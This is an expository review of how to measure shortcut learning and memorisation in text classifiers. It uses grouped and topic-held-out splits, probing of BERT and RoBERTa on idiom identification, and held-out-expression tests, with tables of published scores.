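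Sometimes several groupings are reasonable. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) used 1.26 million purchase records from California and Washington State. The classifier reads a short description, such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT", and assigns a standard product code. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so in a random split about 61% of the test descriptions also appeared in the training data. Gupta compared this with a split that kept all copies of a description on the same side, counting descriptions as copies if they differed only in capitals, punctuation or spacing.

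The random split overstated the accuracy of the models that work by matching words by 0.8 to 8.6 points. These are the scores for California at the most detailed level of product code:

| Model | Random split | Grouped by description |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common code | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 45.9% | 40.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 43.0% | 34.5% |
| DistilBERT | 43.8% | 40.4% |

Nearest neighbour copies the code of the most similar training description, so its score drops the most without exact repeats. Naive Bayes adds up evidence from separate words, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT that Gupta fine-tuned. Because the size of the drop depends on the model, there is no standard correction for converting a published random-split score into a grouped one. A random split can also hide which model is better. On the Washington data, nearest neighbour and DistilBERT scored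 almost the same on the random split (87.5% and 87.1%), but DistilBERT did better on the grouped split, with 83.0% against 79.5%.

Gupta also tried holding out the latest purchases, where Naive Bayes scored 41.0% for California, and holding out whole suppliers, where it scored 33.7%. Both splits contain repeated text because many descriptions recur across years and suppliers. Gupta left the repeats in because a working system would encounter them too. The 33.7% is a reasonable forecast for a customer with unfamiliar suppliers, and the 40.8% is a reasonable forecast for a batch of entirely new items.

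### From a gap to a shortcut

Suppose a classifier scores 85% on seen expressions and 70% on unseen ones. The 15-point gap measures the effect of memorising expressions only if the unseen expressions are no harder than the seen ones, the classifier had as much to learn from in both cases, the label mixes match, and nothing else relevant changes along with the suspected cue. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly divides a drop in performance into the parts caused by a larger share of hard but familiar examples, a changed relation between features and label, and examples that were rare or absent in training. A broken shortcut fits the second cause best, but the raw gap includes the effects of all three.

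Differences in difficulty can severely distort the gap between scores on seen and unseen descriptions, as Gupta's figures show. On California's random test set, naive Bayes scored 56.0% on descriptions it had seen and 31.9% on those it hadn't, a gap of 24.1 points. But it scored 40.8% on the grouped test set, where every description was unseen. Gupta points out that near-duplicates and shared brand names remain in training after grouping, and that the grouped training set is more varied.

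There is probably also a selection effect. If 80% of rows go into training at random, an item bought only once is always unseen if it is in the test set. For an item bought ten times, the chance that a given test row has no copy in training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The unseen rows of a random test set are therefore mostly rare purchases, which are likely to be harder. The grouped test set also includes common items.

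The 31.9% figure is still useful for some purposes. In the product Gupta's company sells, a lookup handles familiar items and the classifier gets only the rest. Reviewers at three organisations accepted 32.4% of the classifier's 1,084 suggestions on those remaining items. The two percentages may be close partly by luck, since acceptance rates at the three organisations spanned about nine percentage points.

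Keeping the test examples fixed and changing only the training data controls for difficulty. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models that face new conditions, gives the example of detecting heads of wheat in photographs. The training pictures are from Europe and the test pictures are from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads there are harder to pick out, and a low score could be due to that rather than the change of continent. The researchers therefore trained a second model after replacing some European pictures with North American ones, keeping the total about the same. On the North American test pictures, average accuracy was 49.6% without North American training data and 63.3% with it. Both models were tested on the same pictures, so the 13.7-point gap can't be due to harder pictures.

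For idioms, one would train a classifier without any "blow trumpet" sentences and a second with a few of them in place of other sentences, then test both on the remaining "blow trumpet" sentences. Repeating this until every expression has been held out prevents a few unusually hard ones from determining the result. *WILDS* allows a simpler comparison between seen and unseen groups when there are many interchangeable groups and the training groups are chosen at random, because the two sets should then be about equally hard on average.

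Performance also depends on the amount of training data. In the activity data, error on new people fell from 27% to about 7% as the classifier learned from more people. Holding out a fifth of the expressions likewise leaves fewer to learn from, which may make the classifier worse on any sentence. Little raised this objection to Saeb and colleagues, arguing that removing everything from one person may remove an essential part of the pattern. The classifier would then underfit, capturing only part of the information that could predict the label, and the drop in performance would not show that it had been recognising people. Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so it should be tested on them.

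A subject-wise score can be a reasonable estimate of performance on new patients even when the drop from the record-wise score is a poor measure of how much the classifier relied on identity. Some researchers report both scores for this reason. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs, calls this the best practice because record-wise testing overestimates performance and subject-wise testing underestimates it. Subject-wise testing doesn't always underestimate performance, since its score in the simulation was about right, but this is a real risk with 24 animals. Discarding rows until both training sets have the same number is an easy partial remedy, but it doesn't equalise the number of groups. The replacement design comes closer to doing that.

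A majority baseline, which always predicts the most common training label, shows whether a change in label mix contributed to a fall in scores. When Gupta grouped by description, this baseline moved only from 3.7% to 4.1%, so the mix of codes explains little of the fall in the other models' scores. When Gupta held out suppliers, the baseline fell to 0.1%. Suppliers sell different things, which may explain some of naive Bayes's 12-point fall on that split. Stratified splitting reduces this problem but can't always remove it.

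The hardest condition to meet is that only the suspected cue differs. A model can't recall the usual label for a new expression, but the expression's words and figurative meaning are also unfamiliar. A careful reader who had never come across "blow the whistle" might struggle with it too, without relying on a shortcut.

A random-representation baseline helps to separate word recognition from other information a probe might use. The researcher replaces each word's embedding with a fixed list of random numbers, which lets a probe recognise words from its training data but carries no information about their meaning. If this probe matches the one trained on real embeddings on seen expressions, word recognition is enough to explain the seen score. If it then drops to the majority baseline on unseen expressions while the real probe stays above that baseline, the real embeddings must supply additional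 information, though this could still be information about topic.

Researchers can also test the suspected cue on its own. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) used brain recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. A classifier trained to detect depression had an AUC of 0.9996 under a random split and 0.939 on new people. They then trained a classifier only to recognise individuals and replaced each name it gave with that person's diagnosis. The resulting diagnoses had an AUC of 1.000. Identity alone was enough to produce the inflated score, although this doesn't prove that the depression classifier used it. That classifier still scored 0.939 on new people, so the recordings seem to contain some real sign of depression too, or another cue that carries over between people.

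A sharper test for memorised expressions, which needs no unseen groups, is to compare accuracy on sentences that have their expression's usual label with accuracy on sentences that have its rarer label. A classifier that has only memorised each expression's usual label gets every sentence of the first kind right and every sentence of the second kind wrong, so in the twelve-example table it fails only on examples 4 and 8. A classifier that uses the context should do about equally well on both.

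Chance can also produce a gap, and the usual error bars understate how easily. They treat rows as independent, but if a classifier misreads an expression once, it will probably misread it again. Bayizere gives an extreme case, a test set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Only four of those were critical cases, so misreading a single sentence would change recall on the critical class by about 25 points. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent rows as

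*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of rows, *m* the average number per group, and ρ the correlation between results in the same group. The 1,234 idiom sentences described earlier come from 26 expressions, or about 47 each. If ρ were 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 120 independent sentences.

The remedy is to compute the interval over groups. This means drawing 26 expressions at random from the 26, allowing repeats, recalculating the gap, and repeating the process a couple of thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Aggul resampled participants in this way. The best ADHD model, a neural network, had a balanced accuracy of 0.734, with an interval from 0.656 to 0.804 despite about 15,000 windows of data. Random splits understate this uncertainty. In the depression study, the standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.0004 under the random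 split and 0.045 under the subject-wise one, and Ugail and colleagues call the smaller figure misleading. Varoquaux warns that small test sets make error estimates unreliable, and recommends repeated splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the data.

### When there is no gap

A classifier can score equally well on seen and unseen groups and still rely on a shortcut. Little gives a hypothetical example in which all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients. A classifier that detects age would also do well on the held-out people, because the healthy ones are younger there too. Subject-wise testing wouldn't expose this shortcut, and Little worries that readers would trust the result more because the researchers had followed the recommended procedure.

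The same could happen with idioms if most of the idiomatic sentences came from newspapers and most of the literal ones from an encyclopedia. A model could then predict the label from writing style for every expression, including the held-out ones. Testing on held-out topics can also fail to expose shortcuts when those topics share content with the training topics.

A gap can also disappear by accident. If losing a shortcut lowers a classifier's score by ten points but the held-out expressions happen to be ten points easier, the two scores will match. With few groups, the interval may be too wide to show whether the classifier memorised anything. For example, a measured gap of 1 point with an interval from −10 to 12 is compatible with no memorisation or a good deal of it.

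When researchers suspect a particular cue, they can build a test set in which that cue no longer predicts the label. Varoquaux describes a project that estimated age from brain scans. Older people tend to move more in the scanner, and movement affects the images, so the model might have been using movement to predict age. The researchers tested it on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were unrelated, and it could still predict age. The equivalent for idioms would be a test set in which every topic had as many literal sentences as idiomatic ones.

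## Holding out topics: the topic-aware probing experiments

To find out how much BERT and RoBERTa depend on subject matter, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher trained probes on idiom sentences from one topic and tested them on sentences from others. They call the method topic-aware probing.

The work grew out of a dispute about word order. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher cite several 2021 experiments in which models like BERT did almost as well as before on popular benchmarks after researchers shuffled the words of sentences. Either the benchmarks were too easy, or the models relied mostly on which words occur together. But other researchers had recovered grammatical structure from BERT's embeddings, and a 2022 experiment found some word-order information even in models trained on shuffled text. Shuffling also changes the embeddings in later models. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence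 of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated how many independent dimensions the embeddings vary along in five models with about 7 billion parameters each. On ordinary text the number peaked partway through the layers, but on shuffled text it stayed low throughout. However, a model can encode word order without needing it for a particular task, so researchers have to test each task separately.

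### One topic at a time

Topic-aware probing has six steps:

1. Sort the sentences into *n* topics.
2. Divide each topic into five folds with the same label mix.
3. Pick a topic and train a probe on four of its folds.
4. Test the probe on the topic's remaining fold, which gives a seen score.
5. Test the same probe on the corresponding fold of every other topic, which gives the unseen scores.
6. Repeat until every fold of every topic has had its turn.

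Each topic yields 5 seen scores and 5 × (*n* − 1) unseen scores, so with ten topics, each has 5 seen scores and 45 unseen scores. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher ran the procedure ten times, asking for 5 topics, then 10, and so on up to 50. The right number isn't obvious, because broad topics blur distinctions and narrow ones leave little training data. The published scores are averages over all ten runs.

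They found the topics with latent semantic indexing, which starts from a table of how often each word appears in each sentence and finds a small number of patterns that together reproduce the table as closely as possible. If "trumpet", "concert" and "orchestra" often appear in the same sentences, one pattern can cover all three. Before building the table, they reduced words to their dictionary forms, so that "blew" and "blowing" both count as "blow", and gave less weight to words that appear in many sentences.

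This design avoids two of the problems that make seen-unseen gaps hard to interpret. The seen and unseen scores come from the same probe, so a difference in the amount of training data can't explain the gap. Each fold also serves as the seen test for one probe and as an unseen test for *n* − 1 others, so both averages cover the same sentences and neither set can be harder.

However, the method doesn't test for the simplest topic shortcut, used by the program that answers "literal" for music and "idiomatic" for business. Each test fold contains only one topic, so the program would give every sentence in it the same answer, and its AUC would be 0.5 on both seen and unseen topics. A gap between seen and unseen topics can arise only from cues that work within one topic and fail outside it. For example, "angel" and "yellow" might go with literal trumpets in the music sentences but not help a probe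 classify sentences about sport.

Some topics are too small to divide into folds, because each fold needs at least one idiomatic and one literal sentence. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher call a topic with fewer than five sentences of either kind a tail topic. They repeatedly merge two randomly chosen tail topics until at most one is left, then merge any remaining tail topic with a randomly chosen larger topic. For example, a cookery topic with 20 idiomatic and 3 literal sentences and a sailing topic with 9 and 4 would become one topic with 29 and 7.

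Merging narrows the measured gap because cues specific to cookery help with only part of the "seen" test fold. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher point out that merging can therefore hide a real gap but would not create one. The idiom data had no tail topics when they set the number of topics to 5, but 18 when they set it to 50.

### Idioms, swapped words and two baselines

The idiom data consists of English sentences that each contain one of 53 verb-noun expressions, such as "blow whistle". Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher started with 2,979 sentences and dropped those that human annotators couldn't classify, which makes the task somewhat easier than classifying sentences in ordinary text. That left 2,566 sentences, 2,016 idiomatic and 550 literal. Always answering "idiomatic" would be right 79% of the time, so they used AUC instead of accuracy. They did not hold out expressions, so the same expression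 can appear in both the training and test sets.

The researchers used the base versions of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Each model has 12 layers, and each layer revises the embeddings from the previous layer. At every layer, the researchers averaged the word embeddings in a sentence to get a sentence embedding. They trained a separate probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, for each of the 12 layers in each model, which made 24 probes in total.

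Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher compared these with two baselines. The first used GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed embedding based on how often it appears near other words in a large body of text. They averaged the GloVe embeddings of each sentence's words and treated the result as a measure of how well a probe can do using topic alone. For the second baseline, they gave every sentence its own list of 768 random numbers, so the probe could learn nothing that applied to a new sentence.

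As a control, they also used a task for which topic should be useless, detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped. A swap keeps the same words, so the topic doesn't change. The dataset has 119,998 sentences, exactly half of them with a swap.

These are the average AUCs:

| Embedding | Idioms, seen | Idioms, unseen | Swapped words, seen | Swapped words, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
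| Random | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| GloVe | 0.775 | 0.657 | 0.509 | 0.501 |
| BERT, first layer | 0.790 | 0.692 | 0.533 | 0.522 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.861 | 0.771 | 0.945 | 0.936 |
| RoBERTa, first layer | 0.814 | 0.681 | 0.742 | 0.719 |
| RoBERTa, best layer | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.939 | 0.931 |

In every layer of both models, the gap is at most 0.026 for swapped words and between 0.088 and 0.133 for idioms. The method therefore doesn't produce a large gap on every task, and some of what the probes learn about idioms is specific to a topic.

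The comparison between the two tasks isn't quite fair, because the control has about 47 times as many sentences. A probe trained on a few dozen sentences is unlikely to learn a general rule and may pick up words specific to its topic instead. Running the control on a random sample of 2,566 sentences would show how much the size difference matters.

BERT's scores on idioms rise until the eighth layer and RoBERTa's until the tenth, and then both decline. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher think the last layers do worse because they specialise in the models' original training tasks. The gap changes much less from layer to layer than the scores on swapped words do. BERT's first layer resembles GloVe on both tasks, but RoBERTa's already detects many swaps.

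RoBERTa's gap on idioms is larger than BERT's in all 12 layers. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher suggest that RoBERTa may depend more on co-occurrence because it learned only to fill in blanked-out words, while BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence follows another. But the models also differ in other ways, including the amount of training text, which *Dive into the Chasm* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2024) gives as 160 gigabytes for RoBERTa and 16 for BERT. Despite the larger gap, RoBERTa's best layer beats BERT's even on new topics.

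### Eight more tasks

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher then applied the method to eight more tasks from a widely used set published in 2018. In three of them, the probe has to identify whether the main verb is past or present, whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural, and whether its object is singular or plural. In another three, it has to identify the sentence's length, the depth of its grammatical tree, and which of 20 top-level phrase patterns it has. In the last two, it has to detect whether two joined clauses have been swapped and whether a noun or verb has been replaced by another.

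The AUCs below are for seen topics, with the seen-unseen gap beside each:

| Task | GloVe | Gap | BERT, best layer | Gap | RoBERTa, best layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object number | 0.860 | 0.072 | 0.906 | 0.048 | 0.897 | 0.057 |
| Tense | 0.928 | 0.060 | 0.950 | 0.035 | 0.943 | 0.045 |
| Subject number | 0.876 | 0.052 | 0.922 | 0.035 | 0.916 | 0.032 |
| Sentence length | 0.866 | 0.039 | 0.960 | 0.022 | 0.981 | 0.013 |
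| Top-level phrases | 0.898 | 0.032 | 0.942 | 0.022 | 0.941 | 0.023 |
| Tree depth | 0.695 | 0.028 | 0.734 | 0.037 | 0.730 | 0.033 |
| Swapped clauses | 0.530 | 0.015 | 0.741 | 0.036 | 0.751 | 0.031 |
| Replaced word | 0.526 | 0.014 | 0.650 | 0.013 | 0.665 | 0.012 |

From these scores they derive two measures of how sensitive a task is to topic:

*S*₁ = GloVe seen − random seen

*S*₂ = GloVe seen − GloVe unseen

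Across the eight tasks, the two measures correlate at 0.80, which Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher take as a sign that the measures are consistent. Part of this correlation arises because both formulas start from the same GloVe score. When that score is close to chance, as it is for replaced words, it can barely fall on unseen topics, so both measures have to be small.

The measures also differ on idiom identification, the task that matters most here. It is the most topic-sensitive of the ten tasks by *S*₂ (0.118) but only sixth by *S*₁ (0.270), behind tense (0.414) and even sentence length (0.356). Adding idioms and swapped words to the other eight tasks lowers the correlation to 0.58.

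Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher next compared *S*₂ with how well the language models perform. The correlation is 0.28 for BERT and 0.33 for RoBERTa, and they conclude that tasks less sensitive to topic tend to be harder for these models. These correlations are weak support for that conclusion, because with ten tasks a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

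The correlations also depend heavily on which tasks are included. Recalculated from the published scores, they are about 0.31 for BERT and 0.37 for RoBERTa across all ten tasks, close to the reported figures, but about 0.73 and 0.69 across the eight in the table. The eight tasks alone therefore support the conclusion much better, but they put BERT slightly ahead of RoBERTa, which reverses the published order. Idioms and swapped words both don't fit the pattern. The models' scores on idioms are middling despite the large GloVe gap, and the swapped-word task is the least topic-sensitive of all, yet BERT does better on it than on seven of the other nine.

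### Do the models rely primarily on topic?

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude that BERT and RoBERTa rely primarily on topic, though they also encode other information. For idioms, the best evidence is GloVe's performance on seen topics, where its AUC is 0.275 above chance, compared with 0.361 for BERT's best layer and 0.393 for RoBERTa's. GloVe's margin over chance is therefore 76% of BERT's and 70% of RoBERTa's. If GloVe contains only topic information, then topic is enough to achieve most of the larger models' margin over chance.

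The scores on unseen topics suggest that topic plays a much smaller role than "primarily" implies. When the topic changes, BERT's best layer loses 0.090 of its 0.361 margin over chance, or about a quarter, while RoBERTa's loses 27% and GloVe loses 43%. BERT's advantage over GloVe also carries over to unseen topics, where it is 0.114, compared with 0.086 on seen topics. The percentages are only rough, because AUC doesn't divide neatly into shares.

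The two calculations differ so much partly because GloVe contains more than topic. Averaging discards word order, so averaged embeddings would score near chance on swapped words however much other information they held. This weakens Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's argument that GloVe's near-chance score on that task supports treating it as a topic baseline. GloVe's score of 0.928 on the tense task is more informative. Some topics may favour the past tense, but a much simpler explanation is that the average contains traces of words such as "was" and "went".

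In the same way, GloVe's averages for the idiom sentences include the words of the expression. A probe could learn that sentences with "see" and "stars" are usually literal. This is lexical memorisation, but it would look like topic information in the GloVe baseline's score. The random baseline can't correct for this because it gives each sentence numbers unrelated to its words. The random-representation baseline would be better suited because it gives each word fixed random numbers. Another useful test would leave the expression out of the GloVe average. If the score stayed near 0.775, the surrounding words would be enough to produce it, and the case for topic would be much stronger.

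New expressions may explain part of the gap between seen and unseen topics, since many expressions occur mainly in a few topics and a new topic often contains new ones.

But a good score on unseen topics doesn't rule out every use of topic. A probe that relied on whether an expression fits its surroundings would still work on new topics, so the seen-unseen gap wouldn't reveal it. Peng, Feldman and Vylomova (2014) built a classifier on this idea in *Classifying Idiomatic and Literal Expressions Using Topic Models and Intensity of Emotions*. The cue can fail, as in a passage they quote about cricket, whose author wonders who "blew the whistle" on a scene in the dressing room. The phrase is idiomatic there, even though a whistle fits easily into a text about sport.

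Another objection is that the results vary too much to trust. For GloVe and for the best layer of each model, the standard deviation of the gap is larger than the gap (0.112 against 0.090 for BERT). These figures seem to measure the spread among individual topics, which have tiny test sets. With 50 topics and no merging, an average topic would have 51 sentences, 11 of them literal, so each test fold would have about ten sentences, two of them literal. Ranking one literal sentence wrongly could change the AUC by as much as 0.5. Even the random embeddings, which have no real gap, have a standard deviation of 0.120.

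The average over many topics is much steadier. After merging, the ten runs have roughly 200 topics. If these were independent, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.12/√200, or 0.008, but all ten runs divide up the same 2,566 sentences, so the true uncertainty is greater. Even so, a gap of 0.09 or more is probably real. The difference of 0.015 between the gaps for BERT's and RoBERTa's best layers is much less certain. Seeing it in all 12 layers adds little evidence, since every layer's probe used the same sentences.

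The safest conclusion for these two models is that topic-specific cues contribute noticeably to their success with idioms, but most of their margin over chance doesn't depend on having seen the topic. Holding out topics can't show how much of the rest comes from recognising the expression.

### Larger models and later tests

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher left models that predict the next word, such as GPT and Llama, for future work. The closest test of such models is by Waldis and colleagues, who held out topics in data on arguments. They used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy, each labelled as for, against or neutral. They trained linear probes to predict the label, testing some on the topics they had trained on and others on new topics. These are the macro F1 scores, in percent:

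| Model | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 41.6 | 34.1 | 7.5 |
| BERT | 56.9 | 43.0 | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa | 51.8 | 40.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-2 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.8 | 44.2 | 22.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 65.2 | 41.6 | 23.6 |
| Pythia 12B, duplicates removed | 66.1 | 50.4 | 15.7 |

Llama 2 and Pythia, both from 2023, are about a hundred times the size of BERT. Llama 2 leads BERT by 9.9 points on seen topics but by only 1.2 on unseen ones, so here most of the larger model's advantage does disappear when the topic changes. Part of the reason may be the task, because what counts as being "for" something depends on what it is. Learning what supporters of nuclear energy tend to write does little to help a probe recognize supporters of gun control. Size isn't the only thing that affects scores on unseen topics, since a version of Pythia trained on text with the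 duplicates removed scored almost nine points higher on them than the ordinary version.

The gap also depended on the task. Averaged over GloVe and seven small language models, it was 11.0 points for arguments and 4.5 for recognising names of people, places and organisations, but only 1.2 for grammatical relations between words and 0.5 for parts of speech. The gap was larger on tasks that concern meaning, which fits the contrast between idioms and swapped words.

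Waldis and colleagues also tried removing topic information from the embeddings. They first measured how strongly each word *w* is tied to a single topic, using

*r*(*w*) = max over topics *t* of log(odds of *w* in *t* / odds of *w* in the other topics).

"Reactor" would have a high *r* in this data, and "the" a low one. They trained a linear model to predict from a word's embedding whether its *r* was low, medium or high, deleted the part of the embedding that the model used, and trained new probes on what was left. Performance dropped most for GloVe and RoBERTa, while BERT depended much less on this information. That supports two of Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's claims, that GloVe is heavily topical and that RoBERTa relies on topic more than BERT does. But the method removes information about how topical a word is, which is not quite the same as information about which topic it belongs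 to.

Other researchers have run the 2018 probing tasks on newer models without holding out topics. Cheng and colleagues did so with their five models and found that scores rose from poor to fair around the layers where the number of dimensions peaks. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) used tasks from the set, with 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences per task. Such scores measure what a probe can extract from a model's embeddings, but not how much of it would carry over to a new topic.

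Research on idioms in large language models has mostly taken other approaches. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, suspect that high scores on existing idiom benchmarks come from shortcuts in the data, and they built a set of contrasting examples to test whether models use context. *Tug-of-war between idioms’ figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2026) traced how models that predict the next word process an idiom. It found one pathway that favours the figurative meaning and a more direct one that favours the literal meaning. This is evidence that the models represent both meanings and keep them available, but it doesn't show how far the choice between them depends on topic.

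## Holding out expressions: idioms and metaphors

A probe that does well on new topics may still be recognising expressions from its training data. Researchers can check this by holding out expressions instead of topics. This approach has a precedent in work on relations between words. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) studied classifiers that decide whether the first word in a pair is a kind of the second, as a dog is a kind of animal. If most training pairs ending in "animal" are correct, a classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal", even "piano, animal". The paper calls this lexical memorisation.

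To prevent this, they used a lexical split, in which no word appears in both training and test pairs. Scores fell, but a classifier that saw only the second word still did almost as well as one that saw both, because it had learned which words tend to name categories. A lexical split stops a classifier from recalling particular words, but the classifier can still use a general property of words instead of the relation between them.

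### Six unseen idioms at a time

Most early idiom classifiers handled a single expression each, so nobody could test them on new ones. In *Idiom Token Classification using Sentential Distributed Semantics*, Salton, Ross and Kelleher (2016) trained one general classifier on 28 expressions. They used Skip-Thought, a 2015 model that learns to represent a sentence by predicting the sentences before and after it. Every expression was in both the training set and the test set, with about the same share of idiomatic uses in each.

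Their classifier had an average F1 of 0.83 on the label *idiomatic*, but only 0.15 on "see stars". Just 3 of the 49 training sentences with "see stars" were idiomatic, so a classifier that had memorised the expression's usual label would miss the idiomatic ones. The low score is consistent with memorisation, but it is weak evidence because each test set had only two idiomatic "see stars" sentences.

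*Leveraging distributed representations and lexico-syntactic fixedness for token-level prediction of the idiomaticity* (King and Cook, 2018) described generalising to unseen expressions as a known challenge and left it to future work. *Contextualized Embeddings Encode Monolingual and Cross-lingual Knowledge of Idiomaticity* (Fakharian and Cook, 2021) tested classifiers on expressions missing from the training data and concluded that contextualised embeddings contain knowledge of idioms that isn't tied to particular expressions.

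In 2022, Nedumpozhimana and colleagues ran an unseen-expression test on the 28 expressions, which they noted Salton and colleagues had not done. In each of 50 runs, they picked 6 expressions at random, trained on sentences with the other 22, and tested on sentences with the 6. They compared BERT with Skip-Thought, using similar small neural networks as classifiers for both, and also tried a linear classifier for Skip-Thought.

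In the table below, macro F1 is the average of the expressions' F1 scores, and micro F1 pools all the sentences. The last two rows are calculated from Salton and colleagues' sentence counts and show what two simple programs would score:

| Classifier | Macro F1, seen | Macro F1, unseen | Micro F1, seen | Micro F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-Thought, linear | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
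| Skip-Thought, neural network | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| BERT, neural network | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Always "idiomatic" | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Expression's usual label | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

BERT loses 0.05 of macro F1 on unseen expressions, and Skip-Thought loses 0.07 or 0.09. BERT does as well on unseen expressions as the linear Skip-Thought classifier does on seen ones. Skip-Thought beats a baseline that always answers "idiomatic" by only 0.03 on unseen expressions. BERT beats that baseline by 0.10 on unseen expressions and 0.15 on seen ones, so it loses roughly a third of its advantage.

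Macro F1 is a poor measure of memorisation here. A program that always gives each expression's usual label scores only 0.61 on seen expressions, because it never answers "idiomatic" for the eight that are mostly literal and so gets an F1 of zero on each. It would do better on unseen expressions, where it answers "idiomatic" by default. Micro F1 is a better measure. By that measure, the program's score falls from 0.83 on seen expressions to 0.77 on unseen ones. BERT's score drops by about as much but is higher on both. Memorised labels could therefore explain the size of BERT's drop, but not its score on unseen expressions.

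The size of BERT's drop is uncertain. Across the 50 runs, the standard deviation of its unseen macro F1 was 0.069, larger than the drop, and the seen score comes from a single split. Holding out 6 expressions also removes about a fifth of the training data, which could lower the score even without memorisation.

The split is also less strict than Levy and colleagues' version. Of the 28 expressions, 21 share a verb with at least one other, such as "pull leg", "pull plug", "pull punch" and "pull weight". When "pull plug" is in the test set, the classifier has usually trained on other expressions with "pull". A strict lexical split would hold out all four together.

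### Training on a single expression

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also trained a separate BERT classifier on each of 26 expressions. They tested it on other sentences with the same expression and on sentences with the remaining 25. The average AUC was 0.95 on the expression it had trained on and 0.71 on the others. These are some of the individual results:

| Training expression | AUC, same expression | AUC, other expressions |
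|---|---|---|
| "hold fire" | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "blow whistle" | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| "pull plug" | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| "make face" | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| "see star" | 0.98 | 0.48 |

A classifier that had only memorised an expression's usual label would give every sentence in the middle column's test the same answer, and its AUC would be 0.5. The scores in that column are high, so the classifier must have learned something about the context that works for one expression but often fails for others.

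Two "see stars" sentences quoted by King and Cook suggest how a classifier could learn cues specific to one expression. The literal sentence tells the reader to look into the night sky to see the stars, and the idiomatic one is about a football team that was "seeing stars" after letting in two early goals. A classifier could learn that "night" and "sky" indicate the literal meaning, but this would not help it with expressions about whistles or plugs.

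The "see star" classifier also had only five idiomatic sentences to learn from, so each round of five-fold cross-validation trained it on four of them and left one for testing. Its score of 0.98 is therefore an average over five tests with one idiomatic sentence each. This score doesn't contradict the F1 of 0.15 that Salton and colleagues reported, because the two results come from different embeddings and because a classifier can rank an idiomatic sentence above the literal ones and still label it literal.

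To find out which expressions were most useful in a larger training set, Nedumpozhimana and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's success among its players. The expressions are the players, and the team's success is the AUC of a classifier trained on them. In the version they used, an expression's value is

value(*e*) = average AUC with *e* in training − average AUC with *e* removed.

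There are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible subsets of the 26 expressions, too many to try. So they sampled two subsets per expression in each of five folds, and trained a classifier on each subset with and without the expression. That took 26 × 5 × 4 = 520 classifiers. The average gain in AUC from adding an expression ranged from 0.020 for "see star" to 0.053 for "blow whistle". Each average is based on only ten comparisons, so small differences between expressions mean little.

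An expression's Shapley value correlated at 0.86 with how well a classifier trained only on that expression did on other expressions, but at only 0.23 with how well it did on the same expression. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that the values measure how much training on an expression helps a classifier with other expressions. This result follows partly from the method, because they tested on all 26 expressions and each one is only a small part of the test data.

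They also tried to explain why some expressions help more than others. An expression's Shapley value correlated at 0.34 with how closely its topics match those of the whole dataset, at 0.20 with how fixed its wording is, and at −0.10 with how far its idiomatic and literal topics diverge. It correlated at 0.17 with the expression's number of sentences and at 0.02 with the share of those that are idiomatic. With 26 expressions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.39 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so none of these is reliably different from zero.

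In a final experiment, they held out a fifth of the expressions and chose training expressions from the rest in order of Shapley value. Seven were enough to reach an AUC of 0.87 on the held-out expressions. This method worked better than choosing at random, but they had calculated the Shapley values with all 26 expressions in the test data. The held-out expressions therefore influenced the choice of training set, which probably makes the result somewhat optimistic.

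### A cue that needs no labelled examples

Some information about a new expression is available without labels. Fazly, Cook and Stevenson proposed in 2009 that idiomatic uses tend to keep a standard form, such as "see stars" with an active verb, a plural noun and no "the". King and Cook describe how to find that form. One counts how often the expression occurs in each of 11 grammatical patterns in a large body of text and calculates

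*z* = (*f* − mean of *f*) / standard deviation of *f*,

where *f* is the expression's frequency in one pattern, and the mean and standard deviation are over all 11. Patterns with a *z* above 1 count as standard forms. A program that answers "idiomatic" for standard forms and "literal" for everything else was right 74.9% of the time on 14 expressions, in data where 63% of the sentences were idiomatic.

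King and Cook then added this one piece of information to averaged word embeddings, and accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.2%. Their classifier had trained on the same expressions, so they didn't test it on unseen ones. But the rule would work for any expression common enough for its forms to be counted, and a classifier that had learned the rule could apply it to idioms it had no labels for. Applying the rule isn't the same as understanding the sentence, since people also use the standard form literally.

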